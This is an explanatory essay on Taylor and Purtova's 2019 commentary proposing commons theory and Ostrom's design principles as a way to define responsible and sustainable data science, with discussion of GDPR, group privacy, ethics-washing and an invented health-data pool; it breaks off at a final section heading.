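# Linnet Taylor and Nadezhda Purtova on "What is responsible and sustainable data science?"

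## What did Taylor and Purtova ask, and what did they propose?

Data science involves collecting digital data in bulk and analysing it by computer to find patterns, predict what people will do or guide a decision. In July 2019 Linnet Taylor and Nadezhda Purtova, who both then worked on law and technology at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, published *What is responsible and sustainable data science?*, a six-page commentary in the journal *Big Data & Society*. They observed that more and more people wanted data science to be responsible and sustainable, but that there was no agreement on what would make it so. They proposed approaching the question through the theory of the commons, a body of research on how people look after shared resources such as fisheries, forests and grazing land.

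This account of the commentary is based on its abstract and on short descriptions of it by the journal issue's editors and by Purtova and a later co-author. Arguments from elsewhere are attributed to their sources by name.

### The authors

Taylor came to data from development studies, where she wrote her doctoral thesis on how the internet spread in Ghana. *Global Data Justice* (Taylor, Richterich and Abend, 2019), an interview, traces her later work to a tension between two disciplines. By around 2005, mobile phones had reached most lower-income countries, so researchers could follow people's movements and transactions there without visiting. Development scholars hoped to use this data to count people whom no state had properly registered, and so to serve them. Surveillance scholars, who mostly studied rich countries, warned that such visibility exposes people to manipulation and exploitation,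 and Taylor thought both groups had a point.

She responded with the idea of data justice, set out in *What is data justice?* (2017). It means fairness in how the data people produce makes them visible, how it represents them and how others treat them as a result. People should have some say over their visibility and protection against discrimination that works through data. They should also be free to use a technology or stay off it, so that a school, in an example from the interview, could not insist that parents reach it through WhatsApp. *Group Privacy* (2017), which she edited with the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the legal scholar Bart van der Sloot, starts from the observation that large-scale analysis is seldom aimed at any one person. Analysts sort people into types, and a decision about a type can hurt the people it covers even if nobody has identified any of them.

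Purtova is a lawyer who has spent much of her career on the question of what personal data is. Utrecht University, where she now holds a chair, lists among her main works a 2011 book on property rights in personal data and "The law of everything", a 2018 article on the breadth of the legal concept. She brought economics into this work with a 2017 chapter on health data. As Purtova and van Maanen (2022) recount in *Thinking of data as an economic good*, the chapter applied commons theory to personal data, so she first had to decide what the shared resource was. She ruled out health data because any data can become health data, and people can only govern a resource with stable boundaries. She settled on people, platforms and data taken together, which she called a data ecosystem. The European Commission's CORDIS page for a project Taylor led, *Global data justice in the era of big data*, lists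 the 2019 commentary among the project's publications, but the commentary's commons theory can be traced most clearly to Purtova's chapter.

### From health data to governance principles

The commentary formed part of a special theme, a set of contributions on one subject, that Tamar Sharon of Radboud University and Federica Lucivero of the University of Oxford edited for the journal. In *The expansion of the health data ecosystem*, Sharon and Lucivero (2019) write that what someone buys, eats or posts online can now count as health data. Much of it comes from consumer devices outside any clinic, and companies such as Apple and Google have made themselves hard for medical researchers to avoid. All the contributors started from the view that more individual control over data would not prevent the harms of this expansion, and they looked for collective forms of control.

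Taylor and Purtova write in their abstract that responsibility and sustainability are becoming central issues as health data science expands, and that support for both values is growing. But the two concepts "prove slippery" when people apply them across a field that is now global and includes companies, universities and governments. Without settled meanings, it is hard to set goals or limits for data scientists. Taylor and Purtova also see a risk that these groups will disagree fundamentally about the principles of governance. They argue for a commons framework because it offers guidance on setting such principles where many parties share a resource.

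Writers on data use "responsible" to mean different things, and they have continued to do so since Taylor and Purtova's commentary. *On moving targets and magic bullets*, a 2015 article on linking health records in the UK, treats responsible data management as the professional management of risk. The risks include stigma, economic threats and loss of trust as well as invasion of privacy, and they remain even when a disclosure is lawful. *TAPS Responsibility Matrix* (2023) defines responsibility for a project's designers through transparency, accountability, privacy and societal values, an agenda that data science has largely borrowed from other fields. *Behavior Matters* (2024) sets shared value as the objective, meaning better models as well as benefits to society. In *Responsible data science is a responsibility for all*, Fest, Wieringa and Wagner (2022) emphasize the role of data professionals,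 having studied the gap between their daily practice and the legal and ethical frameworks that apply to them.

These definitions are compatible, but a project can meet one and fail another. Suppose a watch manufacturer gives its customers' heart-rate records to a university hospital, which uses them to train a model that predicts heart disease better than the old one did. The project has produced shared value, but its transparency depends on what the manufacturer told its customers, and whether anyone has managed the risk of stigma depends on who may see the predictions, such as insurers. The manufacturer, the hospital and the health ministry could reach opposite verdicts on the project, and each would be right by the definition it chose.

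Taylor and Purtova attribute the trouble to a lack of clarity, which is probably only part of the cause. A company and a patients' association can understand each other's definitions and still want different things from the same records, and a better definition will not resolve that conflict. If anything, this strengthens the case for a commons framework, since commons theory deals with users who have competing interests but need shared rules.

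It is less clear how firmly Taylor and Purtova stood behind the framework. Sharon and Lucivero group the commentary with an article by Barbara Prainsack as work on the framework's limitations. They say that Taylor and Purtova call for more attention to which stakeholders data practices affect, and agree with Prainsack that a framework made for physical commons does not transfer easily to data. Purtova and van Maanen give a more confident reading, in which the commentary offers a roadmap to sustainable governance in the form of principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom developed for shared resources. Purtova co-wrote the commentary, so this reading presumably reflects what she meant, but it is a single sentence in a long review of other people's work. In the abstract, Taylor and Purtova modestly present the framework as "one approach to this problem", which is compatible with both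 readings. The framework may be useful for identifying which questions people need to settle and still need adapting before it fits data.

### What has to last

The meaning of "sustainable" is less clear than that of "responsible", because people apply the word to quite different things. Lucivero (2019), in *Big Data, Big Waste?*, which came out five months after the special theme, applies it to the natural environment, where it means meeting human needs without depleting global resources or making them unusable for future generations. Data centres use growing amounts of electricity to run and cool their servers, and they keep diesel generators for power cuts. Manufacturing the equipment takes a great deal of energy, and discarded hardware pollutes, especially where informal recyclers burn it to recover copper and gold. In 2014 a United Nations expert group recommended using data to pursue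 the Sustainable Development Goals. Lucivero objects that the group overlooked the environmental footprint of the data itself.

People who run data platforms tend to use "sustainable" in a more mundane sense, to mean that the platform will still be working in ten years. *Data Lakes, Clouds, and Commons*, a review of platforms for genomic data, says a platform's governance agreements should cover its sustainability as well as its development, operation and use. Someone has to keep paying to store and clean the data that researchers submit.

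In commons theory, a resource is sustainable if it lasts and stays in good condition while people keep using it. A fishery, for example, is sustainable if this year's catch leaves enough fish to breed. A commons argument needs this sense of the word because it is about how users avoid ruining what they share. It offers little guidance until someone has named the resource and explained how use could damage it.

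Environmental impact and upkeep can both fit this framework, but only if the resource changes. Lucivero's definition already includes depletion, but of energy, minerals and a habitable climate. Data scientists share these with everyone else, so rules among the users of a data set would address only a small part of the problem. For upkeep, *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022) makes the change. It examines communities that publish and maintain open data, and argues that the resources for maintaining the data's quality are scarce, since the data does not run out. Villagers sharing a pasture must limit their consumption, whereas an open-data community has to encourage people both to use the data and to contribute more of it, within what its maintainers can handle. *Data commons* further broadens what is to be sustained to include the community that governs the data.

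As Purtova and van Maanen summarise her 2017 chapter, careless use wears away something larger still, the fabric of society. The 2019 abstract by Purtova and Taylor refers only to "shared resources" in general, so its meaning depends a good deal on which resource a reader has in mind.

### Four kinds of goods, and a tragedy

Economists have a standard way to tell which resources users can ruin. They sort goods, meaning anything people want, whether or not it is for sale, into four kinds based on two properties. Subtractability, or rivalry, is how much one person's use reduces the quantity or quality left for others. Excludability is how easily people can be kept from using the good.

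| | Hard to exclude people | Easy to exclude people |
|---|---|---|
| **High subtractability** | Common-pool resource: a fishery | Private good: an apple |
| **Low subtractability** | Public good: national defence | Club good: a toll road |

Nobody can eat an apple that someone else has eaten, and an apple's owner can lock it away. National defence protects every resident at once, and a government could not easily withdraw it from one household. A driver leaves a toll road as good as it was, and the barrier stops anyone who hasn't paid. In a fishery, every fish one boat catches is lost to the others, and open water is hard to fence.

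Purtova and van Maanen point out that both properties come in degrees. People can listen to a street musician without leaving less for others, until the crowd fills the street. Technology can also change which category a resource belongs to. A public good may become a common-pool resource that needs monitoring and protection once people have the means to exploit it.

The classification is meant to match each kind of good with a way of supplying it. Markets supply apples well because growers can withhold them and so can charge for them. People benefit from defence whether or not they contribute, which encourages free riders, so states pay for it out of taxes. A common-pool resource already exists, and the worry is that its users will destroy it.

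The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave this worry its famous name in "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 article in *Science*. His example was a pasture open to all. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose ten herders share the pasture. An extra cow earns its owner 1 unit, but the grass it eats costs the herders 2 units in total, split evenly among them. The owner gains 1 and loses only 0.2, so even herders who are neither foolish nor malicious have a reason to add a cow. If all ten do so, each gains 1 and loses 2, which leaves them all poorer than if they had left their herds alone.

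Purtova and van Maanen report that Hardin saw two ways to avoid the tragedy. Private property rights could let a market allocate the resource, or a government could manage it centrally. Ostrom and her followers studied real common-pool resources and found that users could also avoid the tragedy by governing a resource collectively. Her laboratory work suggests that Hardin's herders fail because they never talk to one another. *Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012)* describes games in which players who could not communicate did not cooperate, as economic theory predicts, while players who could talk even informally solved the problem easily.

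"Commons" can also mean something that people own and manage together, whatever its physical properties. Purtova (2021), in *Important questions to answer before talking of "data commons"*, distinguishes the political claim that people should hold data in common from the claim that data is a common-pool resource, which concerns what happens to data when it is used. Someone can believe that citizens should control data in place of a few technology companies without believing that data wears out. Ostrom's principles come from research on common-pool resources, so Purtova thinks it is a mistake to apply them because of the political claim alone. She allows that some of them may transfer to a limited extent, since people who own a thing together also have to solve problems of cooperation.

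## Why are legal compliance, ethics codes and individual rights not enough?

Data scientists in Europe already work under a detailed law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over data about them. Many of their employers have also adopted codes of ethics. A framework borrowed from the management of fisheries and pastures is worth adopting only if these tools leave important problems unsolved. Several scholars, including Taylor and Purtova in other work, have argued that they do.

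It is unclear how much of this argument appears in the 2019 commentary, whose abstract mentions neither ethics-washing nor individual rights. Sharon and Lucivero's account suggests that Taylor and Purtova shared the doubts about individual control raised in the special theme, but the detailed arguments come from other works.

### A law that applies to nearly everything

The GDPR applies only when someone processes personal data, meaning "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Purtova (2018) argues in *The law of everything* that almost any data will soon meet this definition.

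A person is identifiable if the organisation holding the data, or somebody else, is reasonably likely to be able to single them out, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Technology improves and data accumulates, so data that was anonymous when collected can become personal later without changing. By 2000, ZIP code, date of birth and gender were together enough to identify 87% of the US population. In 2008, researchers used the public Internet Movie Database to re-identify people in a supposedly anonymous set of film ratings from 500,000 Netflix subscribers.

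The words "relating to" are even broader. In 2007 the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, said that information relates to a person if it is about them, if someone is likely to use it to evaluate or influence them, or if its use is likely to affect their interests, even slightly. The EU's Court of Justice took a narrower view in 2014, when it held that the legal analysis in an applicant's file was not the applicant's personal data. But in *Nowak*, in December 2017, it ruled that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were both the candidate's personal data because of their content, purpose and effect.

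Purtova's own example is weather data from Stratumseind, a street of bars in Eindhoven. The city, the police and private companies set up sensors there, including cameras, sound sensors, WiFi trackers and a weather station, to help predict and prevent disorder. The rainfall data is not about anyone, but it goes into a database that the partners are likely to use to influence visitors' behaviour, for instance by adjusting the street lighting, so it relates to the visitors by purpose. Because the WiFi and video data also make those visitors identifiable, the rainfall data is arguably personal data.

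Purtova welcomes this breadth, because she thinks any data that can affect people should trigger some protection, but she worries about the duties that come with it. An organisation that controls personal data has to define its purpose, find a legal ground, check that the processing is fair and necessary, keep the data accurate and be able to demonstrate all this. If nearly all data is personal, nearly everyone has these duties nearly all the time, and nobody can carry them out properly. She expects firms to buy trust marks and certificates that make them look compliant, and overworked regulators to enforce the law selectively. A firm could then be certified even if nobody had seriously considered whether its project was fair.

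What counts as health data changes in a similar way. This matters because the GDPR prohibits processing "data concerning health" unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In the United States and Canada, the category depends on who collected the data and why. In Europe, it includes data from any source that reveals something about a person's past, current or future health, as Shaw and Sekalala (2023) explain in *Health data justice*. In *Health data for common good* (2016), a chapter that she and van Maanen date to 2017, Purtova had already concluded that any data can become health data.

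Schneble, Elger and Shaw (2020), in *All Our Data Will Be Health Data One Day*, distinguish four kinds of health data. A medical record is direct health data, and an exercise log is indirect health data. Analysts can also infer health data by combining addresses, shopping records or driving behaviour with other data sets. The fourth kind is "invisible" health data, whose relevance to health only some future machine may detect. No organisation can classify this kind correctly today. A supermarket could check its records against the law in January and be holding health data by June because an analyst has found a new way to combine them.

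Purtova's argument is partly a forecast. In 2018 she thought the broad definition of personal data was not yet causing trouble, in part because data scientists often failed to recognise such data when they had it. *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the 'Law of Everything'* (2023) replies directly that the concept is broad but has limits.

European governments have so far declined to narrow the definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws that would have modified the definition for pseudonymised data, in which a code typically replaces each name and someone keeps the key separately. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Commission cited a September 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice affirmed that such data can be personal in certain circumstances.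 A draft circulated among the member states in February 2026 removed the change. In October the member states settled their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The member states will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

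Keeping the definition leaves open how much it protects people. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb objects that the same position creates "massive loopholes for AI" elsewhere in the GDPR.

Compliance has another weakness, which does not depend on any forecast. A company that waits for its data to fall into a protected category may act only after the harm is done. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, recount a case from a data protection conference in which a system on a production line measured workers' average speed at a task. Workers it judged to be below average lost their jobs. On the view they report, the data became personal only when it harmed the workers, so the employer's duties under the GDPR began only then.

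### Groups that nobody joined

People can refuse consent, or ask to see, correct or delete data about them, only if they know someone is using it. Taylor and colleagues doubt that people can know this in an age of large-scale analysis, when there are too many databases for anyone to keep track of. The analyst also creates the group by choosing which property to look for. On a bus, someone looking for children who need an adult with them will pick out different passengers from someone looking for pensioners entitled to a discount. The passengers may not know that either group exists. Helm's literature review, *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data*, also identifies this lack of awareness as a main challenge.

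A decision about such a group can therefore harm people who never shared any data. In an invented example, 50 of the 1,000 adults in a neighbourhood agree to share readings from a health app. Ten of the 50, or 20%, show early signs of diabetes, compared with 8% of adults nationally. An insurer buys this figure, which contains no names, and raises premiums for everyone in the neighbourhood.

The other 950 residents did not consent. They cannot ask the app company to show or delete their records, because it has none. The 50 do have these rights, but using them has little effect. If one of the ten with signs of diabetes withdraws, the rate only falls to 9 in 49, or about 18%, and the insurer has no reason to change its mind. The estimate may also be too high, since people who worry about their health are probably more likely to install the app. If the true rate in the neighbourhood is 8%, then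 920 residents without signs of diabetes are paying for a risk that the insurer has overestimated.

Better consent would not solve this. Schneble and colleagues call current consent to data sharing largely blind because it is so broad. They also object that the terms are long and hard to read, and that people often have no equivalent service to use instead. They suggest standard terms, perhaps in the style of nutrition labels or comics. These might help the 50 app users understand what they were agreeing to, but the other 950 people would not be shown the terms.

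The GDPR's broad definition of personal data does give the residents some protection. Once the insurer applies the neighbourhood's score to a named customer, the score relates to that customer by purpose and effect, so on Purtova's reading it is personal data and the customer can ask to see it. Correcting it is harder, because the address is accurate and the average may be too. But if a gym chain uses the same average to decide where to open a branch, it makes no decision about any named resident, and it is hard to say whose data it has used.

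Defenders of data protection law can fairly object that this treats the law as if it consisted of consent forms. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that informed consent plays a limited role in continental European law. The app company would have to specify a purpose before collecting the readings and assess whether any new use was compatible with it. For some processing, it would also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which means examining the risks to people and taking measures to reduce them. These duties hold whether or not any user complains. *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation* develops the point into a general theory. It treats privacy as an individual's right to prohibit something. It considers data protection law closer to the regulation of a public utility, because the law shapes the conditions under which everyone collects, uses and transfers data.

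This reply is right about the law, and it weakens any claim that the GDPR protects people only one at a time. But it does not show that the neighbourhood is fully protected. The duties apply when the company computes the average, but a buyer who receives a truly anonymous figure has none until it applies the figure to somebody. The company also makes the assessment itself, and may not think of the 950 people who are not its users. One of Purtova's proposals would close part of this gap by requiring an assessment of likely impact for all automated processing of information, whether or not it counts as personal. The EU is discussing a lighter regime. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission's text would "streamline" impact assessments.

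Individual rights can also help a group whose members know they have something in common. On the German news site netzpolitik.org, under the heading *Digitaler Omnibus*, Muna Turki reported in November 2026 that Uber drivers had defended their rights as workers by requesting their data under the GDPR. Drivers know who they work for and can compare what they receive, whereas the residents in the example may never learn that an insurer has grouped them. Taylor and colleagues conclude that wider ideas of privacy should supplement individual control, which seems to suit these cases better than abandoning individual control.

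### Washing and weakness

Ethics codes could in principle go further than the law, since nothing restricts them to personal data or to individuals. A common criticism is that companies use them for ethics-washing, which means talking about ethics to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing what they do. A company that publishes a code and drops a harmful project because of it is not ethics-washing, even if it enjoys the publicity. The same is true of a company whose staff sincerely try to follow a weak code, one too vague or too narrow to make a difference. Outsiders may see the same result from a weak code as from ethics-washing, but the remedies differ. A company can strengthen a weak code with clearer rules and real powers of enforcement, but regulators have to step in if the company is using its code to avoid regulation.

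Taylor and Dencik studied how technology companies use ethics, drawing on interviews and observation at companies and public events between 2014 and 2019. They found that codes and principles tended to appear when a company's reputation was suffering and regulation was possible. They also quote the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on artificial intelligence. The group spent months working out "non-negotiable red lines" for the technology, and Metzinger says its industry members then insisted on removing those words. He told the European Parliament that companies cultivate ethical debates to delay enforceable law. This is his interpretation of their motives, but the removal of the red lines is the kind of evidence needed to support a charge of ethics-washing.

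Other cases are harder to classify. Palantir, a US data analytics company, was criticised for its work with immigration authorities and police. It has a board of privacy scholars and a team of engineers who advise on civil liberties. Courtney Bowman, who co-directed the team, told Taylor and Dencik that this was a credible effort and not lip service. Asked whether the board or the team could veto any of the company's activities, Bowman replied, "I wouldn't characterise it as an explicit veto." The company's published principles cover privacy and human oversight, but not whether it should take part in a harmful system. The staff may be sincere, but their efforts may not change what the company does.

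The ethics committee of DeepMind Health, a Google subsidiary that analysed patient data from Britain's National Health Service, looks more like a sincere effort that lacked enough power. Its members signed no confidentiality agreements and could hire outside researchers. They publicly questioned whether DeepMind Health could stop Google from using health data for profit. In 2018 Google absorbed DeepMind Health, and the committee ended.

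Taylor and Dencik find that commercial ethics has much the same weakness as individual rights. It concentrates on individuals, relies on anonymisation to make data harmless, and largely neglects the interests of groups that an algorithm creates. A code that required analysts to obtain consent and remove names would have allowed the diabetes project, even if they had followed it in good faith.

Green (2018), in *Data Science as Political Action*, argues that ethics falls short even when data scientists are sincere about it. One reason is that codes focus on designing technology well, as if its effects depended mainly on its design. Courts could use a perfectly accurate tool for predicting reoffending and still reinforce injustice, because the tool would lend legitimacy to unjust practices and make deeper reform harder. Codes also rarely come with a way to hold anyone to account. Green cites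 a small experiment in which software engineers read the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest professional society in computing, and behaved no differently afterwards. One experiment this small cannot show that codes never work, though Green points to similar results in other fields.

Green concedes that academic ethics is far richer than the ethics technology companies practise. Defenders of ethics can add that a code can lead to regulation. Christiane Woopen, who chaired the German government's Data Ethics Commission, told its open meeting in 2019 that the commission treated ethics as a basis for regulation. Its mission was to suggest possible legislation, so lawmakers could have turned its principles into enforceable duties. In Britain, by contrast, a parliamentary committee wanted a regulatory body for data ethics, but the government created an advisory one.

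Green's remaining objection, which would apply even if ethics codes had a route into law, is that principles such as "contribute to society and human well-being" conceal disagreement about which outcomes are desirable and who should bear the burdens. *Making sense of data ethics*, a study of European policymaking between 2015 and 2018, similarly finds that policymakers used the term "data ethics" without a shared definition, and that every definition involved values and politics. In the diabetes example, the insurer wants accurate prices, a public health agency may want to know where to open a clinic, and the residents may want the clinic without the higher premiums. Each could claim to be contributing to human well-being. Green thinks people can settle such conflicts only through debate and negotiation, which he calls politics. He also thinks data scientists already take part in politics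 whenever they build a tool that helps decide who gets what.

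## How would a commons framework make data science responsible and sustainable?

The kind of negotiation Green recommends often fails, and some groups never start negotiating. Ostrom spent much of her career studying groups that succeeded. In the 1960s she followed a dispute over a groundwater basin on the Californian coast, where private and public water producers had pumped so much that seawater was seeping in. The producers met monthly in a water association, faced each other in court, and eventually asked the legislature and the voters for a special district to replenish the basin.

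She and her colleagues at Indiana University later looked for similar cases around the world. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and 11 had no organisation at all. In Nepal the researchers compared irrigation systems run by farmers with those run by the government, in a data set that grew to 229 systems. The farmers' systems tended to grow more rice, share water more evenly and stay in better repair. The results for forests were more mixed. Legally protected forests were no denser than others, but forests were denser where the groups using them monitored more.

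Experiments suggest that it matters who makes the rules. In one experiment, players who shared a resource could talk and then decide whether to adopt a system of fines. Those who adopted one earned about 90% of the highest possible return. In Colombia, researchers asked villagers how much they would take from an imaginary forest. Some could discuss it among themselves. Others faced a limit set from outside, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection, and took more than those who had only talked.

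These findings count against Hardin's pessimism, but Ostrom warned that many groups had struggled and failed, and that handing a resource to its users could fail just as privatisation or state control could.

### Eight principles and a method of analysis

Ostrom first hoped to find particular rules that successful groups had in common. The case studies defeated her, because they contained 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take or do. She gave up on specific rules and looked for broader regularities, which she published in 1990 as eight design principles. In a later wording, which she adopted in part from other researchers, they are roughly these:

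1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and users who benefit more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Users, or people who answer to them, monitor both the users and the condition of the resource.
5. Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users have a quick, cheap and local way to settle disputes.
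7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. If the resource is part of a larger system, several layers of organisation govern it, from local to large-scale.

Ostrom drew up this list by comparing communities that lasted with communities that failed. The communities did not have the list in mind when they made their rules, and she later thought "best practices" might have been a clearer name for it.

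Evidence supports the principles fairly well. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies and coded 77 cases. A case supported a principle if the community followed it and succeeded, or did not follow it and failed. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones. The nine least favourable studies were abstract works with little or no data of their own, so much of the criticism was theoretical.

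The review establishes an association, and some of the causation may be reversed, since a community with a thriving fishery can more easily afford to monitor it. The cases also come mainly from forests, fisheries, irrigation systems and pastures, so the evidence is good for villages that share water but much weaker for companies that share data.

Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework is a method for describing any situation in which people's choices affect one another. An analyst records the physical conditions, the community and the rules people actually follow, then works out what each person can do, what they know and what they stand to gain or lose. The analyst then looks at the outcomes and how they change the conditions for the next round. The method works equally well on failing and thriving fisheries, unlike Ostrom's design principles, which are findings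 about what the thriving ones share.

The distinction matters for the 2019 commentary because Purtova and van Maanen conflate the two when they call its roadmap Ostrom's "IAD principles". They presumably mean the eight design principles, since the IAD framework contains no principles of good governance. The abstract of *What is responsible and sustainable data science?* refers to a "commons analytical framework" that offers "useful signposts", which could describe either. In practice a group would probably want both the framework, to find out why its members behave as they do, and the principles, as a list of arrangements to consider.

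Some advocates of data commons, such as the European think tank Open Future, deliberately do not start with Ostrom's principles. Open Future's *Data Commons Primer* (2022) calls for governance suited to the characteristics of each kind of data, because health records differ from data about shipping. This is a reasonable warning against using the principles as a checklist, but Ostrom would have agreed with much of it, since she also rejected policies that treat every resource alike and her second principle requires rules that fit local conditions.

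### What the users share

Before anyone can apply the principles to data, they have to decide what the shared resource is. Ostrom faced a similar problem when she and Charlotte Hess studied scholarly knowledge in 2003. As Purtova and van Maanen recount, Hess and Ostrom divided it into ideas, the books and files that express them, and the libraries and networks that store those books and files. When journals went digital, publishers gained control over access and smaller libraries were left worse off.

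Commons scholars distinguish two kinds of problem. An appropriation problem is a conflict over who gets access to the resource and its benefits, as when a small library cannot obtain a journal. A provision problem is the difficulty of keeping the resource in existence and in good condition. Purtova and van Maanen infer that limited access to journals also creates a provision problem, because researchers who cannot read existing work will produce fewer new ideas.

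Purtova had been developing a similar approach to personal data for several years. In *Illusion of Personal Data as No One's Property*, Purtova (2013) described an "ecosystem" of people, the platforms that attract them and collect data about them, and further data that companies infer. A company that controls a platform can keep individuals and competitors away from this data. Purtova concluded that personal data had become a rivalrous resource, and that the real question was who should own it.

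Purtova's 2017 chapter moved from ownership to the problems of sharing. It still treated the data ecosystem as the resource, but compared its parts to those of a fishery. In a fishery, the fish population is the stock that produces the fish people catch. In the data ecosystem, people are the core resource, and the data collected about them is the benefit. Ecosystems can also overlap, and small ones can sit within larger ones. A hospital's patients, software and records could be one ecosystem within a national health system.

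The comparison explains why Purtova worried less about running out of data than about harm to society. A fishing fleet can land plenty of fish this year while destroying the population that would have supplied next year's. Similarly, companies might collect more data every year while harming the society it comes from. Purtova therefore defined subtractability broadly enough to cover the survival of social values. At the extreme, she feared the "extinction of society" as people would like it to be.

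In the abstract of her chapter, Purtova names two dangers: individuals lose power relative to the information industry, and a few companies in that industry enclose the data, keeping it for themselves. Enclosure is an appropriation problem because it concerns who benefits. Loss of individual power seems to belong to the provision problem, which is the damage to the fabric of society. If people are the core resource, a population that companies can easily steer is a resource in worse condition, however much data it produces.

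The chapter identified these problems without proposing solutions, and Purtova and van Maanen present the 2019 commentary as the next step.

### Four organisations and a pool of health records

In an invented example of how the principles might work, a hospital, a university, a drug company and a health app maker share a pool of patient records. Patients have agreed to research that the four approve together. Each organisation can also reuse the records without that approval, for instance to choose which customers see advertisements for diet pills.

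The organisation gains 10 by reusing the data without approval. But patients hear about it and some withdraw, which makes the pool less useful, and each of the four organisations loses 4. The one that reused the data still gains 6 overall, while the group gains 10 but loses 16, leaving it 6 worse off.

| Organisations reusing records without approval | Result for each that does | Result for each that does not | Total for the four |
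|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | −4 | −6 |
| 2 | 2 | −8 | −12 |
| 3 | −2 | −12 | −18 |
| 4 | −6 | – | −24 |

Whatever the others do, an organisation is 6 better off if it reuses the records. If the other three reuse them, the fourth loses 12 if it doesn't and 6 if it does. So all four reuse the records and each loses 6, although each would have lost nothing if none had. The organisations use up patients' willingness to take part, just as the herders in Hardin's example use up the grass on a shared pasture.

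The mechanism resembles one the political scientist Priscilla Regan proposed in 2002. According to Purtova and van Maanen, Regan expected people to resent secondary uses of their information and withdraw from the market for that information, leaving it incomplete, inaccurate or out of date. Purtova and van Maanen dispute whether this means the data itself wears out, but the four organisations have a problem either way.

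They could begin by setting boundaries. Listing the members is easy, but defining the resource is harder because a record's meaning changes when somebody links it to shopping or location data. The agreement should therefore list the permitted links as well as the data sets. It helps a little that Cox and colleagues found strong evidence for clear boundaries around users but only moderate evidence for those around the resource.

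Purtova and van Maanen point out that hospitals routinely produce health records but do not benefit immediately from analysing them, while sharing the records costs them money for infrastructure, staff and legal compliance. If the hospital in the example bears these costs and the drug company makes the profits, the hospital has little reason to keep the records in good order. Under the second principle, the drug company would pay a larger share of the upkeep.

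The most important decision is who makes the rules. Suppose the four organisations make them alone, and the app company proposes selling average disease rates by neighbourhood to an insurer. The sale earns 10, and no patients withdraw because none hear about it. The four lose nothing, so they could approve the sale unanimously and share the money. They would keep the pool in excellent condition and follow all their own rules, even if residents then pay higher premiums.

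The third principle excludes this arrangement if "people whom the rules affect" includes patients and residents. The principle also fits the concern for affected stakeholders that Sharon and Lucivero find in the commentary. Patients could elect members of the body that approves each use. Residents are harder to include because, as Purtova acknowledges in her chapter, groups created by algorithms are too changeable and opaque to make decisions for themselves. The pool could give a seat to a public health agency or a residents' association, though either might represent them badly.

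People have tried or proposed arrangements of this kind. *How private individuals maintain privacy and govern their own health data cooperative* examines MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative, as a way to build linked data sets and make them available to researchers. It contrasts such cooperatives with health apps, whose users have little control over their data and do not know where it is stored. Open Future's *Towards a European commons for electronic health data* addressed the much larger European Health Data Space, the EU's system for sharing health records, while it was still a proposal. It called for access conditions that reflect the public interest, and for participation and democratic oversight by society as a whole. A cooperative can ask its members to vote, but hundreds of millions of Europeans would need representatives, who may be as remote from an individual patient as a company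 is.

Someone has to check that members follow the pool's rules. The organisations could log every use of the records and appoint an auditor who answers to the members and the patients. The auditor would also monitor the condition of the pool, including how many patients withdraw and whether the old or the poor are disappearing from the records, because a pool could keep growing while becoming useless for studying the people who had left.

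Which penalties will work depends on how often the auditor catches breaches. Suppose that an organisation caught in a first breach must hand over the 10 it earned. If a breach is worth 6 to the organisation before any penalty, this deters it only if the auditor catches more than 60% of breaches. For a second breach, the pool could suspend the organisation for a year. If a year's membership is worth 20, suspension works once the chance of being caught exceeds 30%. Low first penalties leave room for honest mistakes, such as a researcher misreading an approval, but if monitoring is poor, they also let every member expect to gain from a first breach.

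Some breaches will be debatable. The university might think approval for research on depression covers a study of sleep, and the hospital might disagree. A small panel that includes patients could decide within days, which is better for both sides than a lawsuit or a quiet decision to go ahead.

The remaining principles concern the world outside the pool. Regulators would need to recognise the pool's authority to set its own rules and penalties, but the members could not vote to exempt themselves from the GDPR. Patients would keep their individual rights, including the right to leave if they lost a vote. The pool would also need layers of governance above it, because if the app company belonged to several pools, it could combine their data in ways that no single auditor would notice. The pools might therefore need a common register of uses or a national body to oversee them.

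### What the two words would then mean

In this example, the pool is sustainable if patients keep contributing, the records stay accurate and representative, and the members continue to pay for the upkeep. On Purtova's broader view of what use can damage, people would also have to keep their power to influence what others do with data about them, and the benefits could not all go to one company.

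An organisation acts responsibly if it follows rules that the affected people helped make, contributes in proportion to what it gains, lets others inspect how it uses the records, and accepts the penalty when it breaks a rule. The abstract does not define "responsible" or "sustainable" this way, so these definitions are an interpretation of what the commentary's argument implies.

Under this approach, the parties would first agree on who takes part in the decision, and could then argue about each project on its merits. This would ease the problem of competing definitions, because they would not need to agree in advance on what makes a project responsible. Agreeing on who takes part may be just as hard, since the drug company has an interest in keeping the number of participants small.

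A pool can also be responsible or sustainable without being both. The pool that sells neighbourhood averages to an insurer could last for decades without being responsible. A pool with careful rules and elected patients could collapse within a few years if approvals took so long that the university went elsewhere for its data and the hospital stopped paying to maintain the records.

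## Does the commons framework work for data?

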